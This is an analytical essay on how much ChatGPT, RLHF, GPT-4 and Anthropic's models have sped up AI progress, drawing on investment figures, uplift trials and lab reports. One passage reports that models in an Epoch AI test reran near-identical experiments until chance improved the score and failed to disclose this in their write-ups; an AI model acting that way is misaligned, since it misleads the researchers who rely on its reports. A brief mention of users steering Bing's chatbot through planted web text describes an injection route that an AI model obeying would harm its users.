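Habryka thought it reasonable to attribute 8–20% of the product-related variation to the most successful AI product to date, and said even 40% wouldn't seem crazy.

Once he saw how broadly Habryka defined AI investment, Christiano was probably happy to accept that ChatGPT had raised it by 2–5%. He guessed that such an increase would make powerful AI arrive one to two weeks sooner, or less than a week sooner if the increase lasted only a year.

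The model in which research inputs grow 2.5-fold a year gives similar results. A lasting 2% increase puts the field ln 1.02 / ln 2.5 years ahead, or about eight days, and a 5% increase puts it about 19 days ahead. If the increase lasts only one year, a milestone five years away arrives at most a little over a day sooner, because the field does most of its research much later.

Christiano estimated that, counting effects other than investment, powerful AI would have come 1–4 weeks later if OpenAI had simply not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. They had at first seemed to disagree widely about the $10 billion. They eventually agreed on it, but their timeline estimates still differed by a factor of four to eight.

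### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap comes from how directly the money would go towards advanced AI. A company can spend an AI budget on training a more capable model or on adding a chatbot to its help pages, and the chatbot probably does much less to advance the frontier. Habryka thought a good part of the $10 billion would go straight into building more general AI, so each dollar would shorten timelines three to five times as much as the average dollar of AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3–10 weeks, which accounts for much of the difference.

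Habryka said he was very uncertain about the multiplier. Spending records could narrow the estimate if companies separated the cost of training new models from the cost of serving customers. Some of the serving costs would still count, because revenue from customers pays for later research.

Another part comes from races between companies. Habryka thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made companies compete far harder, and he expected the first wave of investment to attract more. A small chance of a large effect can account for most of an average. If there is a 90% chance that ChatGPT saved five weeks and a 10% chance that it saved 60, the average is 10.5 weeks, although the most likely figure is five. Two people with the same beliefs can therefore seem to disagree if one gives the most likely value and the other gives the average.

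Habryka was even more worried that ChatGPT would bring more companies into the race. He expected regulation to be harder to pass once both Google and Microsoft had committed to AI. Another commenter thought large companies might welcome rules that burdened smaller competitors, and that public alarm could make regulation more likely. These effects could matter a great deal even if they didn't much change when any milestone was reached.

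Christiano put more weight on replaceability, which he called a huge correction. He thought people would have found out how good language models had become anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He therefore argued that it made more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT moved forward and by how long. OpenAI released GPT-4 three and a half months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT set off $10 billion a year of extra investment, and GPT-4 would have done the same by itself, then ChatGPT is responsible for three and a half months of that investment, or about $2.9 billion.

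GPT-4 is a good substitute for ChatGPT in this calculation because it finished training in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT's success can't have prompted OpenAI to build it. But the substitution assumes that GPT-4 would have attracted as much attention by itself, and OpenAI might not have offered it as a free chatbot. The substitution also doesn't work for estimating the effect of OpenAI as a whole, since an estimate without OpenAI would have to exclude both products.

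Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about who else would have used RLHF. Christiano pointed out that John Schulman, who led the team behind ChatGPT, was a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3. He thought Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was also partly motivated by safety, and might have avoided the work if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercial AI. He wanted to see RLHF teams at companies without connections to Christiano's circle. This is a fair test of whether others would have developed the method anyway, though a company may have no such team simply because it hasn't needed RLHF yet.

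### When effects add up to more than the whole

Christiano had at first considered the $10 billion figure unreasonable because many other factors could be given similar credit. His examples included the existence of OpenAI, Microsoft's willingness to fund it, the surprising effectiveness of transformers, and Google's decision not to scale up language models aggressively. If each were credited as generously as ChatGPT, he argued, the total would far exceed 100% of the variation in AI investment.

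He later corrected this argument in Habryka's favour. *Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, and the *standard deviation* is its square root. The variances of independent causes add up to the total variance, but the sizes of their effects don't add up to the total standard deviation.

Suppose 100 independent events each raise or lower AI investment by $10 billion, with equal probability. Each adds 10², or 100, to the variance, so the total variance is 10,000 and the standard deviation is its square root, $100 billion. That is a tenth of the effects' combined size, $1,000 billion, because in a typical year most of the rises and falls cancel out.

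The correction makes Habryka's claim look more modest. If his 50% variation is a standard deviation, it is $100 billion for the low total, so the variance is 10,000. He attributed half of the variance, 5,000, to products. An effect of $10 billion accounts for 100 of the 5,000, or 2%, instead of the 20% in his table. For the high total, the share falls from 8% to 0.3%.

This shows that an effect of $10 billion is possible, but not that ChatGPT had one. The causes also weren't independent, since ChatGPT depended on GPT-3, which depended on transformers. Another commenter pointed out that Google might have invested less in AI if OpenAI had never shown that RLHF worked, or if Google had had different leaders. RLHF and Google's leaders could then each be credited with the whole increase, just as two founders could each be credited with all of a company's success if it needed them both.

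### Whether Bing showed that RLHF was hard to replace

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Users soon found that it could become hostile and erratic in long conversations. Its internal codename was Sydney, and Microsoft later confirmed that it ran on an early version of GPT-4.

The blogger Gwern guessed that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and hurriedly trained its Bing chatbot on example conversations instead. Habryka argued that, if so, Bing showed what happened when a company used the next best method for a few months. The result was a product he called "economically unviable", although its underlying model was more powerful than ChatGPT's. He concluded that the development of RLHF had mattered a lot.

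A commenter accepted Gwern's account but drew a different conclusion from it. Bing's chatbot repeated itself a great deal. In early 2022, text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA chatbot did not, even though OpenAI and Google had trained them without RLHF. This suggests that Microsoft had done the simpler kind of training badly. Bing could also search the web while it talked, so users could steer its behaviour by posting text online for it to find. Bing therefore differed from ChatGPT in its model, its worse training data and its live search, as well as in its lack of RLHF.

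Habryka accepted that poor data might be the explanation, but he was sceptical and offered a bet. He predicted that if Microsoft tried to fix the chatbot with more imitation and no RLHF, it would still fail far more badly than ChatGPT did. The bet would have been hard to settle, because press accounts conflict over whether and when Microsoft used RLHF. One of Microsoft's first remedies was to limit conversation length, the kind of crude fix that Christiano had expected companies to find.

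Another commenter guessed that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones. This could explain why both sides found support for their views. Standard tests mostly measure typical answers, so they would show only a modest gain from RLHF. A large company deciding whether to release a chatbot to millions of people cares more about the worst answers, where the gain might be much larger.

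Even if Habryka was right about Bing, that would show only that imitation was a poor substitute for RLHF in early 2023. To estimate how much RLHF's publication shifted timelines, one would have to know how long Microsoft or Google would have taken to develop it if OpenAI had never published it. Christiano claimed that companies would have developed it once it mattered commercially, and problems like Bing's would have made it matter.

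### How Google and Microsoft reacted

Both estimates depend heavily on how ChatGPT affected Google, OpenAI's largest rival, and Microsoft, its largest investor. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Google declared a "code red", which The Decoder, citing press reports, describes as an order to put generative AI into all of Google's major services within months. Google reportedly planned more than 20 AI products for 2023.

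Google had already been working on a chatbot. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched one "maybe a few months down the line". Pichai said the product still had many problems and wasn't yet good enough to release.

If Pichai is right, ChatGPT brought Google's chatbot forward by a few months. Pichai had some reason to make the gap sound small, but Google did have the models, as Cottier had found when he studied the response to GPT-3. The launch date is also weak evidence about the frontier, because Google could release an existing model sooner without building the next one sooner. If the code red permanently moved researchers and chips into language models, it would have had a larger effect on later models, which Pichai's remark doesn't cover.

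In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI. According to Goldman, OpenAI moved resources into improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including its plans for advertising. Altman also promised that a new reasoning model, which beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, would come out the following week. OpenAI must have been building that model before Gemini 3 came out, but someone who saw only the two release dates might have thought Gemini 3 prompted it.

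Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is better documented because of a lawsuit. GeekWire reports from the trial in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI that in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI. The evidence was an internal email in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, worried that OpenAI might become the next Microsoft and leave Microsoft in the position of IBM. The press reported the planned $10 billion investment in January 2023, when it was easy to connect it with ChatGPT's sudden fame.

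Reports from the time fit this account. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) appeared in October, more than a month before ChatGPT's release. Fortune (2023) reported that the companies had been discussing the deal for months, and that documents sent to investors gave the end of 2022 as the target for completing it.

Microsoft had also invested $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021, before the $10 billion in 2023 (Quartz, 2026). *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) traces the start of this spending to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who wrote that competitors' progress in AI had made him "very, very worried". So Microsoft was already reacting to Google three years before ChatGPT.

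A stock sale in 2021 implied that OpenAI was worth nearly $20 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. In January 2023, Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* reported a valuation of $29 billion. ChatGPT may have contributed to this increase of about $9 billion, but OpenAI had also released or developed several other important products in between. This supports Christiano's view that ChatGPT's reception was unlikely to have added $10 billion to OpenAI's value by then. It doesn't refute Habryka, who said he meant investment across the industry, most of it probably inside Google and in companies other than OpenAI.

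Some of Microsoft's support for OpenAI also displaced Microsoft's own research. GeekWire reports Nadella's testimony that Microsoft couldn't build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. An estimate that counts all of OpenAI's extra chips as a gain for the field would leave out this loss.

The trial evidence indicates that the $10 billion investment, the most obvious spending to attribute to ChatGPT, should not be counted as its effect. ChatGPT may still have affected spending at Google, where it clearly changed priorities, but no comparable documents show what Google had planned to spend. It may also have sped up product launches. In January 2023 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) described AI ethicists' fears that large companies were rushing to market before safety experts could study the risks. Bing's launch a few weeks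 later suggests that competition brought some releases forward.

### Investment after ChatGPT

Analysts often date the AI investment boom to ChatGPT. In CIO Dive, for example, John Dinsdale of the research firm SRG says that spending on data centres has grown especially fast since ChatGPT appeared and "AI fever took hold". The timing suggests a link, but the pattern in the yearly figures is more complicated.

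Stanford's institute for human-centred AI publishes widely used figures for annual corporate investment in AI. According to Digital Applied (2026), these were $360 billion in 2021, $253 billion in 2024 and $582 billion in 2025. Ridwan (2026), in *Global Corporate Investment Value Trends in AI 2013-2024*, reports that the 2024 figure was 25.5% higher than the 2023 figure, which implies about $200 billion in 2023.

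Investment in the first full year after ChatGPT's release was about 44% lower than in 2021. Something other than ChatGPT probably reduced investment in 2022 and 2023, although the timing alone could suggest that ChatGPT drove investors away. Our World in Data warns that interest rates and investors' general mood also affect these figures. ChatGPT may have prevented a deeper fall, but we can't tell from the totals.

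The largest increase came in 2025, when, according to Stanford HAI (2026), private investment in AI grew by 127.5% and investment in generative AI more than tripled. By then ChatGPT was over two years old, and investors had also seen GPT-4, reasoning models, coding agents and fast-growing revenue. ChatGPT could have contributed to all of these, but crediting it with the entire 2025 increase would ignore any effect of the later products.

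These totals also cover only deals, such as acquisitions, share sales and private investments above $1.5 million. They leave out what Google or Microsoft spends on its own data centres and research, where Habryka expected much of ChatGPT's effect. His 2023 range of $200–500 billion included such spending, so it is broadly compatible with the $200 billion in deals.

Large technology companies' capital spending fits the ChatGPT story better. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* finds that it has grown 70% a year since March 2023, to nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. But according to Voronoi, a data graphics site, capital spending at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had already roughly quadrupled between 2015 and 2020, from $23.8 billion to $94.2 billion, or about 32% a year. The comparison is approximate, because the two sources cover slightly different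 companies and may define spending differently. The figures suggest that spending growth accelerated during the boom, but that the companies would have spent much more by 2025 anyway.

The computing power used to train leading language models shows less sign of a change. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, well before ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had sharply accelerated frontier research, we might expect faster growth after 2022. But growth might have slowed without ChatGPT, because labs would have struggled to pay for training runs that cost several times more each year. In that case, ChatGPT had a large effect by keeping the field on its old trend, and the data would show no change.

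A boom after a release can therefore have at least three explanations. The release may have caused it. Investors may have planned their spending before the release, as Microsoft had. Or both the release and the boom may have happened because language models had become useful, which would have attracted money even without ChatGPT. Budgets and plans written before the release are the best way to tell these explanations apart, but most companies have not published theirs.

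### DeepSeek and the stock market

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 had the opposite immediate effect on investors. The model's capabilities were close to those of the best American systems, and it briefly matched the leading American model in February, according to AI to ROI's *The 2026 Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index Report*. Many investors concluded that companies might need far fewer chips than expected. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

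A one-day fall in a company's share price is better evidence of cause than a change over several years, because few other things affect a company's prospects in a day. But DeepSeek had released the model a week earlier, and the shares fell as its free app reached the top of the American download charts, so the shock came at least partly from public attention rather than the research itself. GPT-3 and ChatGPT also drew most of their attention after the public could see or use them.

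Nvidia's $600 billion fall in value was about 60 times Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT, but the two amounts measure different things. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so the fall did not take that money out of AI research that day. Labs also kept the chips they had.

Corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, although some investors had expected DeepSeek's efficiency to reduce spending. Cheaper models can increase the demand for chips, because people find more uses for them, but this doesn't establish that R1 caused the increase. An analyst who looked only at the day of the crash would conclude that DeepSeek slowed AI investment, but could conclude the opposite from the whole year. Neither period shows how much companies would have spent if DeepSeek had not released R1.

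### OpenAI's forecasts before GPT-4

Christiano and Habryka made their estimates after ChatGPT's release, whereas OpenAI tried to predict GPT-4's effect before releasing it in March 2023. OpenAI was concerned that a release could intensify races, weaken safety standards, spread bad practices and shorten timelines, which it called acceleration risk. It gave this risk as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch.

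OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to the GPT-4 launch, such as its timing, publicity or sales strategy, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration.

The forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicising it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI added that recent releases had shown the limits of keeping quiet, especially when a product offers new abilities that anyone can use. This probably refers to ChatGPT, whose success surprised even OpenAI.

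OpenAI also studied how GPT-4 might affect international stability. It expected the main effect to be greater demand for competing products in other countries. It listed factors that could speed up AI, including government innovation policies and the practical knowledge that scientists pass on to one another.

OpenAI didn't publish how many forecasters took part, the questions they answered, the indicators or any of the numbers, so the prediction that a six-month delay would reduce acceleration could mean an effect of two days or five months. OpenAI described its method as experimental and went ahead with the launch in March.

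If OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 longer, until September 2023, the public would have got a model that capable six months later than it did, because no other company released one until February 2024, by Epoch AI's scores. The effect on later models is harder to estimate. OpenAI could have continued its own research during the delay, but rivals would have had six months less to learn from GPT-4. They would also have had less reason to hurry, unless ChatGPT's release was already reason enough.

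Conditional forecasts like these are also difficult to score. Nobody can check the predictions for a September launch, because OpenAI launched in March. But the forecasters presumably also predicted what would happen if OpenAI kept to its plan. If OpenAI published those predictions, outsiders could compare them with what its rivals did over the following year to learn how far to trust the same forecasters' estimates for a delayed launch.

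## Measuring how much AI tools speed up AI research

A lab can test how much a new model speeds up research by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its researchers, or by letting each researcher use it for some randomly chosen tasks and not for others. A large difference in results is then probably the model's effect. The other ways a lab influences the field can't be tested this cleanly, because a published paper, for example, is available to all of the lab's rivals. Nor can anyone observe how research would have gone if GPT-4 had been held back in March 2023.

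The effect on the field depends on who has the tool. While a lab keeps a new tool to itself, only its own research speeds up. If the leading lab builds a tool that makes research 20% faster and sells it after six months, it will have done 7.2 months of work in those six months, so its lead will have grown by 1.2 months. After the sale, rivals speed up too, and the lead stops growing. The frontier moves 20% faster both before and after the sale because the leader has the tool the whole time. If a trailing lab builds the tool instead, the frontier doesn't move faster until that lab takes the lead or the leader buys the tool.

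### Trials with programmers

The best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found that AI made programmers slower. The 16 participants regularly contributed to large public software projects. They listed real tasks they wanted to do, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

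Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

The 19% figure is weak evidence about AI research today. The tools date from early 2025, and only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. The programmers had also worked on their projects for an average of five years and knew them very well, which left less for an AI assistant to add. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the effect they believed the tools had and the measured effect is more worrying, because most of the evidence from inside AI labs is what staff believe.

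METR, which ran the trial, started a second one in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the returning programmers' time by 18% and the newcomers' time by 4% over more than 800 tasks, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and that AI would cut the time by 10% for seven of them and by 80% for the other three. AI would save 31% of the total time, but if the programmer holds back those three tasks, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

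METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Finding people willing to work without AI tools gets harder as the tools become more useful. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured, and larger than in early 2025, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

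### Whether AI can invent a method alone

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a research project without human help. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the human researchers' paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

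GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower. Comparing scores after similar amounts of training time reduced the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither properly disclosed this in its write-up. A person would have had to check everything, which reduces the time such a tool saves.

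Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training still didn't match its result, so implementing an idea was a problem as well as coming up with one. But the test covered only one technique and a handful of attempts. It also doesn't measure uplift, because an agent that can't invent a method alone may still save researchers a lot of time by writing and debugging their code.

AI does much better when someone else has set a precise goal. Anthropic measures how much each new model can speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, so the result doesn't imply that real training runs would become 52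 times as fast.

In another Anthropic experiment, AI agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

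### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase as of May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because extra code is not always useful.

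Some of the additional work would never have happened without AI. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. If nobody would have spent four years on it, Anthropic gained only the benefit of fewer errors, which may be worth much less than four years of an engineer's work.

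Anthropic also tested how well its models judge what to do next in a research project. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, did better than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

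These results show that the models improved over five months, but not that they have better judgement than the staff, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the staff had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the staff had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would do better than the staff about 42% of the time overall.

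OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mostly reports how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000. Agents worked for 3.1 standard working days for every day of human work. Each researcher was also running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but some of the increase could be because OpenAI had many more chips.

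An agent's working day isn't equivalent to a person's. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents also did very little high-level planning. If λ, the exponent for extra research input, is 0.5, adding 3.1 agents per person would only about double the speed of research, even if each agent were as good as a researcher.

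The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal information. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR mainly concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration.

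That conclusion matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a document for investors that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it already has.

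Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The doubling roughly matches public data, which show Anthropic's gains on the ECI rising from about 13 points a year to about 22. The cause is harder to establish because, as METR (2026) explains in a separate note, attributing faster progress to AI requires estimates of what human researchers and additional computing power contributed. Anthropic's computing power also grew quickly in this period, and nostalgebraist theorises that Anthropic was late to benefit from reasoning models, which would also explain part of the increase.

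### What a fourfold gain means

The most widely quoted figure for uplift is the fourfold gain with Mythos Preview from Anthropic's March 2026 poll. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that this could mean several things:

- Anthropic would do equally well if its staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings.
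- Anthropic would do equally well if it had no AI but four times as many similar staff.
- The work that staff did last week would have taken four times as long without AI.
- AI does three quarters of the work, by some measure such as lines of code.

Working four times as fast is worth more than having four times as many staff, because colleagues have to coordinate and some steps can't start until others finish. Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that AI helped Anthropic as much as if its staff had worked about 1.55 times as fast. It would expect much faster AI progress if it thought the figure was four.

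AI can make a researcher four times as fast without making their output four times as valuable. Suppose work that used to fill a 40-hour week now takes 25 hours with AI, and the researcher spends the other 15 hours using AI to make charts and small tools that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The whole week's work would have taken 160 hours without AI, so the researcher is four times as fast. But if the charts and tools are worth as much as 20 hours of the old work, the value of the week's output has risen by only 50%.

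Survey answers show the same difference. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimate for value was 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the wording of the question. Anthropic's poll asked about projects that staff would have worked on without AI, which should have excluded some low-value extra work. METR suspects that many respondents nevertheless considered everything they now do with AI.

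Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more, and METR could check the public work of two of them. It was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

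### From faster work to faster progress

Speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a researcher spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week on programming and AI makes programming ten times as fast, the week's work takes 25.6 hours and gets done only 1.56 times as fast. Even instant programming would make it only 1.67 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

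AI research also needs chips for experiments. Staff who work four times as fast can have more ideas and write more code, but the experiments still have to share the same machines. Redwood Research estimates the combined effect with a simple formula:

speed of algorithmic progress = (labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Labour and computing power are both measured relative to their old levels. If labour rises fourfold and computing power stays the same, algorithms improve about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). But Redwood Research attributes only two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't directly speed up. Overall progress is therefore about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3).

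At that speed, a year's progress takes just under seven months. A leading lab that worked at that speed for a full year would end up about nine months ahead of where it would have been without AI tools. With Redwood Research's own guess of 1.55 for labour, it would be about two months ahead.

The exponents in the formula are also guesses. Redwood Research considers any labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the choice of value changes the results a lot.

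| Gain in labour | Progress if labour's exponent is 0.3 | If it is 0.55 | If it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55-fold, Redwood Research's guess | 1.09 times as fast | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 2-fold | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| 4-fold, the median in Anthropic's poll | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |

Anthropic was more pessimistic about how much uplift speeds up progress. When it introduced Mythos Preview, it estimated that doubling the speed of progress would take an uplift of roughly 40-fold, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's formula requires only about 5.3-fold. The formula would give Anthropic's figure if labour's exponent were about 0.25, just below the range Redwood Research considers plausible. Anthropic may have meant something else by uplift, and Redwood Research asked it to explain.

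Applying the formula in reverse to METR's later assessment of Anthropic gives an estimate of the labour gain. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for more than half of the increase, AI alone has made progress at least 1.5 times as fast. That corresponds to a labour gain of about 2.8-fold or more, well above Redwood Research's guess for Mythos Preview. Both estimates could be right, because Anthropic had better models by October, or one of them could be wrong.

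### Whether the gains sustain themselves

Uplift can grow over time, because better AI helps researchers make still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues model this loop and ask when it would become strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. The answer depends on three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort
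- how much capabilities improve when algorithms improve
- how much effective research effort increases when capabilities improve

For the loop to sustain itself, the two elasticities must multiply to more than one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples, so the elasticity of efficiency with respect to research effort is about one. Judging by past models, a threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points to the ECI. Those seven points would therefore have to triple research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

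The third quantity is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI tools gave no gain in labour at the start and a fourfold gain by the end, each point added about 9%, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and it covers only labour. Under Redwood Research's formula, a fourfold gain in labour makes research about 2.1 times as productive, or less than 5% per point.

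Fairly small changes in the assumptions could still change the conclusion. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the later ones probably helped more. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those added about 17%, which is above the 15% threshold. That threshold assumes threefold algorithmic progress a year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold, which would lower it to about 7%.

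Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also identifies the speed of algorithmic progress as the main uncertainty. In this model, AI has to take over more kinds of research task and also need less compute to run. Otherwise, progress is limited either by the tasks AI can't do or by a lack of chips to run it on all the tasks it can do. Acceleration became self-sustaining in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but in none of the 20% with the slowest efficiency gains. The model leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments or training, so 49% may be too high.

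Labs could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much labs spend on running AI for their own research. They suggest that labs give teams random amounts of labour and computing power, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of each.

### If one lab's tools disappeared

The figures so far compare AI tools with no AI tools. That comparison is suitable for estimating how much AI as a whole speeds up research, but it exaggerates the effect of any one lab. If Claude disappeared, researchers would switch to a model from OpenAI or Google. Claude's contribution as a research tool is therefore the difference between what they achieve with Claude and what they would achieve with the next-best model.

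Rival models often have similar scores. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 points. Three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Epoch AI.

The best tool contributes much less when it is compared with a close competitor than when it is compared with having no AI. Suppose the best tool gives a fourfold gain in labour and the next best is two ECI points behind. If each point raises the gain by 9%, the next-best tool gives a gain of about 3.4-fold. By Redwood Research's formula, progress is 1.76 times as fast with the best tool and 1.63 times as fast with the next best. Over a year, the best tool therefore adds about seven weeks of progress over the next best, compared with nine months over having no AI. If the best tool gives only a 1.55-fold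 gain and the value of each point is reduced to match, it adds about nine days over the next best.

Nobody appears to have directly measured how much more one lab's model speeds up research than a rival's. That would require a trial in which researchers use one model for some work and the other for the rest, but the published trials compare working with AI to working without it. The closest evidence comes from tests in which several models work alone on the same problem.

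Those tests suggest that models with similar general scores can differ a lot at research. Prime Intellect had models from several labs train a small language model in as few steps as possible, without internet access. No model found a fundamentally new method, but Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the others, so a researcher without them would have had to use a much worse model for this task. In Epoch AI's test of inventing a training technique, however, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat Fable 5. The best tool seems to depend on the task, so a researcher who can use both labs' models may gain more than either lab's score suggests.

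The next-best tool might also have been worse if the lab had never existed, because the lab's rivals have learned from it. If the lab's tools vanished today, its rivals would have to find enough chips to serve all its customers. Both effects make the lab's contribution larger than a comparison of today's models implies.

When a lab keeps a model to itself, the comparison is instead with the next-best tool its staff could use. For Anthropic's staff, who had Mythos Preview while the public did not, that was an older Claude or a rival's product. A lab could measure how much more a new model helps by giving it to randomly chosen teams a month before the others. This might also avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second trial, since people who refuse to work without AI may not mind using the older model for a few more weeks.

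## The dispute over whether Anthropic speeds up AI

Anthropic's models help other labs' researchers work faster, which is one part of a longer argument about whether the company should exist. Researchers who left OpenAI in 2021 after a dispute with its leaders founded Anthropic with the stated aim of putting safety first. Because the founders were worried about AI, people ask whether the world is better off than it would have been without Anthropic, a standard they rarely apply to Meta or xAI. The answer depends partly on how many months sooner powerful AI will arrive because of Anthropic, which people have tried to estimate.

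### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company worried about AI would build it. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how well those methods work as models grow. Anthropic expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only work on them could prove it. The company acknowledged that its research might speed up dangerous technology, but thought that staying far behind the frontier would dramatically slow safety research.

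Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

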